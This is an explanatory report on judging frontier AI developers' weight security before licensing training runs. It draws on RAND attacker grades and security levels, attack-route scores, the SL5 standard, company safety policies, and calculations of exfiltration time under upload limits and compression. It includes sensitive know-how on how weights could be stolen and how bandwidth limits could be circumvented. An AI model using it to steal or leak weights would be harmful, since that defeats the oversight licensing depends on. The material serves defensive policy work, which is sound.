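# Judging model weight security before approving frontier AI training

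## Why a training licence would depend on security

A developer today needs no international permission to train a frontier AI model, one at or near the best in the world. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed requiring such permission. Under a licensing scheme, the developer would describe a planned training run to a regulator before starting it, and the regulator would approve the run, refuse it or attach conditions. Several of the proposals would require the developer to show that it can protect the finished model, and the know-how behind it, from theft.

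No international body has the power to approve or refuse frontier training runs, and governments have not agreed on the membership or rules of one. Any account of how such a body would judge a developer's security therefore has to draw on proposals, the practices of national governments and other industries. In this report, the *licensing body* is this hypothetical organisation, the *applicant* is the developer asking it for approval, and the *reviewer* is the person or panel judging the application on its behalf. The *host* is the company that owns or runs the data centre where the applicant trains the model or serves it to users, and is often a different company from the applicant.

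### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts these numbers over months, across thousands of chips, until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the parameters with which a model turns inputs into outputs. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to halt work on AI that far surpasses humans.

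Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer. RAND, an American policy research institute, published a long study of weight security in 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a paper from the same year on the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, repeats the study's reasons for focusing on weights. Weights combine the results of the developer's spending on computing power, on collecting and processing data, and on improving methods. A thief may therefore be able to use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. RAND's researchers said this holds only in some cases. Running a very large model still takes a good deal of hardware and some engineering skill.

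*Algorithmic secrets* are the unpublished methods, code and know-how that let a developer train a better model, or train the same model more cheaply. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an American approval scheme, developers begin each new model with techniques from the open literature but owe most of their progress to their own private research. Better methods can be worth a lot. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B outperformed it on a standard test of knowledge. (How much of that improvement was ever secret is another matter.)

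Someone who steals a model's weights gets one model that is ready to run, while stolen training methods make it cheaper to build a comparable model and later ones. An employee can also carry the methods out in memory, whereas 2 trillion weights are far too many to memorize.

### What the thief gets and the licence loses

A licence binds the company that holds it. A licensing body might approve a training run on condition that the applicant blocks dangerous requests, keeps records of use and shuts the model down if serious problems appear. These conditions all depend on the applicant's staff or the servers it controls, so they would not carry over to a copy of the model's weights running elsewhere.

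Bengio and colleagues compare a stolen model with an *open-weight* model, one whose developer lets anybody download the weights. In either case, a malicious user can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot force a correction onto the copies, and nobody can recall them. Bengio and colleagues regard theft as potentially worse than deliberate release, because the thief may skip the precautions a developer would have taken before publishing and faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains a legitimate company. Closed models are also, on average, more capable than open-weight ones.

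Revoking the licence after a theft would not help, because the licensing body could punish the applicant and stop its servers, but the thief's copy would keep running. In effect, the body would have approved the model for two holders after examining only one.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one reason to judge security before training, even though the developer has no model to steal yet. Governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, and Belfield calls that position untenable when somebody could steal the model in the meantime. Developers also save intermediate versions, known as checkpoints, throughout a run, so a valuable file exists well before anyone has finished testing the final model.

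The other part is timing. A frontier training run lasts several months. Bengio and colleagues think that developers could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. An applicant that starts a run in a poorly secured building will therefore probably still be in one when the run ends.

Licensing would strengthen the case for heavy security around model weights. Without it, one could reasonably object that theft makes little difference. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If anyone will be able to download an equally capable model next year, a theft brings the danger forward by a year at most, and heavy security may not be worth its cost. This objection loses most of its force once a licensing body exists, because the developers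 of next year's open-weight models would need approval too, and the body could refuse it or forbid publication. Theft would then let one actor evade restrictions that still bound everyone else. A security condition makes little sense on its own, however, because a body that demanded military-grade protection from one applicant while letting another publish an equivalent model would be wasting the first applicant's money.

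### Where security enters the proposals

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes a system that would become stricter in stages. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval in advance, as the organisers of rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. The submission would cover the model's expected capabilities, the plans for testing it and the company's information security. Separately, companies would report how they protect the weights, physically and digitally, and the requirements would become stricter and more exact as models improve. He suggests measuring this security on RAND's five-level scale.

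In Belfield's plan, national regulators approve training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write common standards and check that countries follow them. It would check remotely at first, using cryptographic methods, and later by visiting data centres. A companion agreement would deny advanced AI chips to states without an approved regime. The licensing body imagined here would go further than Belfield's agency by deciding on each run itself. His plan depends on frontier training staying so expensive that only five to ten large companies matter. He concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

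*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a treaty proposal, likewise uses a computing-power threshold. Developers above it would undergo audits of their models, governance and information security. Accredited private firms could carry out the security audits, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about the proposal, and member states would have to pause development of a model that government AI safety institutes judged unacceptably risky.

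The closest thing to a worked procedure is the purely American scheme in *Certified Safe*, which borrows from the way US regulators certify aircraft. Any developer planning to use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps in training) would apply to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. The application has five parts:

- a full specification of the model
- a training timetable
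- predictions of what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints
- safety measures
- the certification and security of the sites

Officials could certify a data centre for a single training run, or certify it in advance up to a security level defined by the resources of the attackers it could resist. Similar requirements would apply anywhere else that held the model, the credentials for accessing it or the code for interacting with it. If the model proved more capable during training than predicted, the required security would rise, and a board could pause the run.

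That link between predicted capability and required protection is the best idea in *Certified Safe*, but also the most fragile, because the applicant makes the predictions. The applicant does have a reason to be accurate, since predicting too much means paying for protection it does not need and predicting too little risks a halt. The scheme could also start by requiring approval only before sale, then add approval before training once models became more attractive to thieves. The threat of theft is therefore much of the reason to require approval before training.

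Some licensing proposals treat theft less seriously. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that national regulators issue three licences. A training licence would apply to models above 10^25 FLOP and require a plan for reducing risks, including a way to shut the system down, but it would not explicitly require protection against the theft of weights. A compute licence would apply to cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and an application licence to developers who build on a licensed model.

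The compute licence still matters here because it directly requires the host to track its hardware and know who its customers are. It would also cover relatively small data centres. A data centre exactly at the limit would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a 10^25 FLOP run.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come to security from a different question, how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They point out that many such agreements would require someone to monitor *inference*, the running of a finished model, and that this works only if the monitors know about every copy. They find it promising to use strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, and then to watch that data centre closely.

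On Scher and Thiergart's account, the licensing body cannot check its other conditions on use unless the security condition holds. This is a stronger argument for the condition than a general worry about criminals and spies. The condition conflicts with commercial interests, because a company with customers around the world would like to run its model in many data centres, and each extra site must be guarded and watched. Scher and Thiergart also warn that most of the verification methods they survey need years of research before anyone can use them, and they list securing weights among the tasks that must start early. In more recent work on the general problem, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

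### American control over releases in 2026

The closest thing to a licence in practice is American. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, which removed both from public access.

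OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. In July the administration reportedly cleared a broad release. This chronology comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. CBS News (2026) reported that it had still not published the text on 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are one critic's reading and do not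 independently confirm each other, although the dated events do not depend on how he labels them.

This is a weak precedent for a training licence because each intervention concerned a finished model and the people who could use it. By then the weights existed, and a thief could already have taken them. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sets any requirement for protecting weights. The episode does show that a government can hold back a major developer's model within weeks. It also shows the problem with intervening case by case, because a company cannot prepare evidence for a standard it has never seen.

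### The record of thefts

According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, and news coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case. But stealing weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so the victim may never notice. An intelligence agency that stole weights would keep quiet, and a company that discovered a theft might prefer to do the same. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore poor evidence that present defences work, though it isn't evidence of hidden thefts either.

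Related incidents are easier to find. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with taking confidential AI technology and passing it to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The alleged theft was by an insider, who did not need to break in from outside.

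The campaigns in that headline used a different method, *distillation*, which means putting many questions to a strong model and training another model on the answers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (small chunks of text) from American models this way since 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency and one of the three, describes the campaigns as "industrial-scale".

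Distillation copies some of a model's abilities through its ordinary public interface, and the weights never leave the developer's machines. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to count distillation campaigns as weight thefts or to expect weight security to prevent them. Preventing them requires limits on accounts and close monitoring of how customers use the model.

### A hypothetical applicant

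Suppose a private company applies for a licence to train a model with 2 trillion parameters. It will store each parameter in one byte, so the finished weights will take up 2 terabytes. A single consumer hard drive can hold that much, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours.

The applicant owns no data centre and will train the model in one owned by a cloud company, the host, in another member state of the licensing scheme. The applicant therefore answers to a different government from the one whose laws apply to the data centre. Three hundred people will have some access to the weights or to the systems that hold them.

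## Setting the security level an applicant must meet

Before a reviewer can judge the applicant's plan, the licensing body has to decide which attackers the plan must stop. Defences that would frustrate a lone hobbyist may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, and defences that would stop the latter cost far more. Belfield would have regulators use the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. That report grades attackers by their resources, lists the ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could manage each one, and then defines five levels of defence to match.

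### Five grades of attacker

An *operational capacity* (OC) describes the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
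| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure (an insider has much less money and skill, but has access) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
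| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of them | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades |

The grades apply to operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. A capable criminal group that sends out untargeted attacks is running an OC2 operation. The strongest states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. Whether a state uses an OC4 or an OC5 operation to steal a model depends on how much it wants the model, which in turn depends on what the model can do. This is the basic reason for basing the required security on the model's capability.

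Each budget covers only one operation. A state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again, so RAND warns against judging a defence by the cost of developing an attack from scratch.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched for records of real attacks. They identified 38 *attack vectors*, or routes towards the weights, in nine categories that range from out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in. They included a route if they found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts reported cases that are not public.

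The experts then scored how likely a single operation of each grade would be to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are seven of the 38 (a *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about):

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
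| Finding extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing someone inside | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nine of the 38 routes (eight according to the study's text) score 1 for every grade up to OC3 but higher for at least one state grade. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these routes.

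The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers used a "center of mass" of opinion where they could not calculate an average. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about states. They also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. A score of 4 for bribery therefore does not mean that a syndicate has a 60–80% chance of stealing a frontier model.

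### What a level claims

Each of the five security levels (SL) is defined by the attackers it stops and has a *benchmark*, a list of measures that the researchers thought would roughly achieve that level.

| Level | Definition | Some of the measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to stop amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely to stop most professional opportunists | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centres |
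| SL3 | Likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders | Restricted software interface to the weights, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Likely to stop most standard state operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

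The definitions of the security levels use "likely" for the lower levels but only "plausibly" for the top one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls meant to make the top level attainable by 2028 or 2029, also offers only a posture that "could plausibly thwart" the operations that level covers.

An applicant can implement every measure in a benchmark without meeting the definition of the security level. If an engineer has left a copy of the weights on a forgotten test server, a thief can take that copy however well the applicant guards the others. Another applicant might meet the definition with measures the benchmark does not list. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts disagreed about the upper benchmarks. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could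 seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The definitions are also claims about probability, although nobody has attached a number to "likely". Suppose each OC4 operation has a 10% chance of getting past a defence. Most people would say that defence is likely to stop the operation. If *n* operations try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five attempts and 65% for ten. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and defenders learn from the attempts they detect, but a model worth stealing will attract more than one attempt. A reviewer who finds that an applicant has reached SL4 should therefore state how many attempts they assumed and over what period.

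The benchmarks have another gap because the researchers put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. A score of 1 can mean a nearly 20% chance of success, so an applicant with every SL3 measure may have no protection against a route that a syndicate has a 10% chance of completing.

### Rules, results or both

A licensing body could require specific security measures, such as a system under which two people must approve any access to the weights. It could instead require a result, such as the ability to resist OC4 operations, and let the applicant decide how to achieve it.

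A list of required security measures is easy to check and treats every applicant alike, but it becomes outdated and draws attention away from features peculiar to the applicant's own systems. Rules that specify results avoid those faults, though RAND notes that organisations left to define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what security takes. Such differences matter little when a company risks only its own money, but here the public bears much of the loss, and a failure would become visible only after a theft, if at all.

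A mixed rule seems best. The licence would name the grade of attacker, list a few measures that no applicant may omit, and require a written argument that the applicant's security as a whole would stop that attacker. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-run security foundations, which gives some support to a compulsory minimum. They agreed more about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which contribute most to security, so substitutions are hard to judge. If an applicant wants to drop one measure and double its spending on another, the reviewer can't appeal to any consensus about whether the trade is fair.

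*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the RAND study that extends the security level scale to algorithmic secrets, treats the scale as a guide to what protecting an asset against a given attacker would probably take. It leaves others to judge whether the asset deserves that protection, so the scale does not settle which level to demand of an applicant.

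### Choosing a level before the model exists

Training compute is the easiest basis for that judgement, because the applicant knows it in advance and a reviewer can compare it with the number of chips. But it is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and a licensing body would have to cut its threshold eightfold to continue to cover models with the same capability.

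The body could use a forecast of what the model will be able to do, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Such forecasts are hard even for the company building the model. Anthropic's first safety policy called for tests with a margin for a sixfold increase in scale. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), after a year the company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and its techniques could not predict this confidently. The company relied instead on observation and rough estimates.

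*Certified Safe* would also raise the required level partway through training if the model proved more capable than predicted. This avoids much of the guesswork, because testers examine an actual checkpoint. But it is only useful if the applicant has prepared, since nobody can rebuild a data centre in the weeks between two tests. The licensing body could require an empty, offline store, built to the next level up, before training starts, because an idle file is much easier to guard than a running training system. If a test then raised the required level, the applicant would stop the run, move the checkpoints to the store and destroy the other copies.

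These methods work better together. A regulator can use compute to decide who must apply, the upper end of the capability forecast to set the starting level, and checkpoint tests to raise it.

### What companies and the EU already do

Several AI companies have published policies that tie security to capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eleven of them cover weight security.

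The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do. At least one must be a tier that the developer's model has not yet reached. This requirement is worth copying because it makes a company plan for a model it does not yet have. However, each signatory draws its own tiers, so two companies could place equally capable models in different ones. California's law SB 53 also leaves the thresholds to the developer, which must publish its approach. A company can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), so it has some reason to promise little in that framework.

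OpenAI uses two thresholds in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI then requires "appropriate security controls" while the model is still in development. A model reaches "Critical" if it poses a qualitatively new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. Requiring controls during development suits a training licence well, but the word "appropriate" is unsuitable because it doesn't specify which attacker the controls must stop.

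Google comes closer to naming a required security level. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) attached recommended security levels to its *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026, adds earlier warning points and raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Security Level 2+ is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. These are the attackers in OC3, but Google has not called the new level SL3, so a reviewer would need to find out how the two differ.

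Anthropic has the most explicit scheme and the best-documented retreat. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly at SL4 for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, and for one that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now and to pursue ambitious research on defence against the best-resourced attackers.

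Anthropic's commitment was firmer a year earlier, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the February 2026 rewrite turned SL4 into an industry-wide recommendation and dropped the promise to pause, though it lowered none of the protections already in place. Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it must stop, but the change excluded all sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and does not commit the company to SL3, despite the matching number.

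Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. That argument has some force against unilateral promises but doesn't apply to a licence that binds everyone. The policy is less persuasive when it suggests that developers stop treating one another as threats to their weights once all of them are under a credible safety regime. A government can join a treaty and still spy on other members, and it would have a new motive to do so if its own company's application had just been refused.

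Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores cover only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification, and many used phrases such as "as appropriate" at the most important points. A licensing body could borrow the policies' capability thresholds but would have to write its own security requirements.

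### When attackers use AI

The grades measure attackers in people, months and dollars, and AI lets attackers do more with each. If ten criminals rented AI agents that did the software work of 100 specialists, their operation would resemble OC4 in technical skill. An applicant that met the full SL3 benchmark could no longer expect to stop it, so the applicant would effectively drop a level even though its defenses had not changed.

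Evidence on the size of this effect is incomplete. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack by criminals and states. The AI systems of the time raised the expected harm in seven of them, and AI that could do every task in the study's two hacking benchmarks raised it further. The researchers found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, which counts against any simple rule that every attacker moves up a grade. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack. Language models simulating experts produced the other estimates, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also measured economic damage from cybercrime, which differs considerably from the theft of a guarded file.

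The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that success rates on hacking tasks rose when testers let the models use more tokens. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that earlier evaluations, which used small token budgets, underestimated what an attacker with AI could do. A syndicate with the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation can now spend some of it on running a model for longer to get skills it once had to recruit people for.

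Limited access to the best models still holds attackers back somewhat. The release of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed that the general gap between open and closed models can narrow quickly. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart still found a material gap on hacking tasks. A criminal who downloaded an open model therefore had weaker help than a paying customer of the best closed one, though the customer had to get past the developer's safeguards. Stealing the closed model would remove both limits, so a theft from one applicant could make every other applicant less secure.

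AI should help attackers with some routes much more than others. In the 2024 scores, OC3 attackers got a 2 for access to zero-days on a large scale, and OC4 attackers got a 4. That difference comes largely from skilled labour, which AI can supply. AI seems less able to give a criminal group legal cover or the power to tap a national telephone network. A criminal group using AI would therefore probably match a state at attacking software but stay at a gang's level on other routes. A single scale cannot describe such a group, because each of RAND's grades includes all the abilities of the grades below it.

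The licensing body could keep the definitions and revise the benchmarks. As AI improved, a licence that required the applicant to stop "crime syndicates as they are now equipped" would stay meaningful, while one that required the 2024 list of SL3 measures would slowly become less useful. The body would have to rescore the routes regularly, perhaps every six months, and give each finding about an applicant's level an expiry date. AI also helps defenders, because an applicant can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws before any outsider has access to that model. This advantage lasts until someone steals the model.

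### The applicant under two forecasts

Suppose the hypothetical applicant predicts that its model will help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, and will have no more dangerous ability. For such a model, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, which correspond roughly to SL2. The reviewer should require SL3 instead, because the SL2 benchmark leaves out insiders and this applicant has 300 people with some access. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being willing to help a thief, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 26%.

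If the forecast is that the model could replace the scarce specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, state agencies would want it, and the reviewer should require at least SL4. The data centre's location adds to the case, because the host country's government has legal powers there that a foreign spy lacks. A state might even make the theft a top priority, which would point to SL5, but RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out an SL5 design, but it is for running finished models, and its limited connectivity and fixed software would not suit a training run.

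If the licensing body requires SL3 and the model turns out to be the stronger one, the body can halt the run, but the checkpoints will already have spent weeks or months behind defences not designed to stop a state, and nobody can undo a theft from that period. If it requires SL4 and the model turns out to be the weaker one, the applicant will have bought special hardware, worked more slowly and possibly been delayed by years, and the public will have waited longer for whatever good the model does. The body can relax the requirement afterwards, but by then the applicant will have spent most of the money and time.

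The reviewer can weigh these errors with a simple calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the model is the stronger one, *H* the harm if somebody steals it, *d* the reduction in the chance of theft from moving from SL3 to SL4, and *C* the extra cost of SL4. Ignoring any benefit from better protecting the weaker model, SL4 is worth requiring when *q* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. With invented figures of $100 billion for *H*, 20 percentage points for *d* and $2 billion for *C*, SL4 is worth requiring whenever *q* exceeds 10%, even if the model is more likely to be the weaker one.

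The answer depends heavily on *d*, which the experts disagreed about most. If SL4 cut the chance of theft by only one percentage point, it would not be worth its cost even if the stronger model were certain. The reduction could be that small because SL3 already stops nearly everyone, or because SL4 stops hardly any determined state.

If the reviewer estimates *q* at about 10%, the case is close, and the applicant could start at SL3 on stricter terms. It would build the offline SL4 store first, submit a checkpoint for testing every two weeks, and stop training if one passed the threshold. The stronger model would then spend about two weeks plus testing time behind SL3 defences, when it might otherwise have spent months. The applicant would be taking a commercial risk, because a stopped run could not resume until an SL4 data centre was ready.

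## Reading the plan to protect the weights

If the licensing body requires defences against state agencies, the reviewer needs to know what a serious plan contains. The most detailed public description is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, published as version 0.1 in March 2026. Security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators helped draft it. The version updated in June has 43 controls, or required measures, in 10 families.

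The standard is an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Many entries contain blanks for each organisation to complete, and an overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance. One entry, for example, requires an organisation to prevent data theft and to test its defences at a frequency it chooses. The overlay adds a good deal of guidance on prevention but leaves the frequency blank. An applicant that copied the standard's wording into its plan would leave many decisions unmade, so the reviewer should ask for a value wherever a blank remains.

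Even a plan with all 43 controls would be incomplete, because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare. It is also aimed at OC5 operations, the top grade of attacker, so an applicant that must reach SL4 doesn't have to match it in every respect. It is therefore more useful for finding questions to ask the applicant than for deciding whether the plan passes.

The task force had in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut the model off from the outside world. The hypothetical applicant wants paying customers, so some of the standard's strongest measures will be hard for it to adopt.

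### The network around the weights

The standard places everything that handles the protected model on a network with no outside connection. An isolated area within that network, the *weight enclave*, holds the systems that read the weights directly. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings happen there. The enclave runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code in it interactively. Researchers work on the wider network and send requests to the enclave.

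If the weights stay in an enclave that runs only tested and signed code, an intruder who takes over a researcher's computer can ask the model questions but can't open the file that contains it. This is inconvenient for engineers, who must wait for testing and signing before they can try even a small change. The reviewer should ask how staff would repair a training run that crashed at three in the morning. If they would use an emergency account with full access to the enclave, an attacker needs only that account to reach the weights. Another bad sign is a diagram in which the network is labelled isolated but has a remote maintenance link for the data centre's equipment.

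Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several data centres, because the sites must exchange updates constantly. A single exchange of one byte for each of the applicant's 2 trillion parameters would take 23 days over a link limited to 1 megabyte per second. The task force speculates that some kinds of training could instead use one exchange a day by disk. It also lists as unresolved whether any long-distance link can withstand a top state agency, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.

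The reviewer should read the security plan alongside the training plan. If the security plan promises a single-site enclave but the training plan describes a run across three sites, the applicant has not decided how many sites it will use.

### How fast the weights could leave

The standard's most useful measure, and one of its simplest, is hardware at the enclave's boundary that limits how much data can leave each second. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for this in 2024, noting that weights are far larger than most things people want to steal. The limit works however the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if 10 gigabytes leave a building, nobody has stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its cables.

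The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. A thief can shorten this time by compressing the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times if they accept some loss of accuracy. The applicant already stores each parameter in only one byte, which may use up some of that saving, so the last column of this table assumes a factor of ten.

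| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time after tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 23 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could finish copying the weights before the security team met to discuss the first alarm. At 100 kilobytes per second, the team would have at least three weeks to notice, and if the thief couldn't compress the file, the model would be more than seven months old by the time the copy finished. An applicant that quotes only the uncompressed time overstates its protection. It should state how small a useful copy could be and how long an intruder might go undetected.

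The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves companies to choose a numerical limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". Its appendix lists the right thresholds as an open question, so a licensing body would have to set its own.

The reviewer also needs to check what the limit applies to. If five cables leave the enclave and each has its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, the total limit is 5 megabytes per second. If the applicant later runs copies in ten enclaves, a thief could take a tenth of the file from each. A limit in ordinary firewall software is weak because an intruder with an administrator's password could raise it. Limits on cables also don't stop anyone from carrying data out on a disk. Under the standard, large transfers leave by disk, so the applicant must protect the disks and their encryption keys separately.

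### The trouble with customers

A company can't set the limit on outgoing data below the amount its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. If so, a limit just high enough to serve OpenAI's customers would also be high enough for the whole model to be sent out in about a day.

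A smaller company can work within a lower limit. If an average reply takes up 2 kilobytes, a limit of 1 megabyte per second allows 500 replies a second, or about 43 million a day. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows about 4.3 million a day. Either might suit a new company selling text to businesses, though images and video would reach the limit much sooner. The applicant also has to set the limit for its busiest minute rather than its average one, which leaves spare capacity that a thief could use at quieter times.

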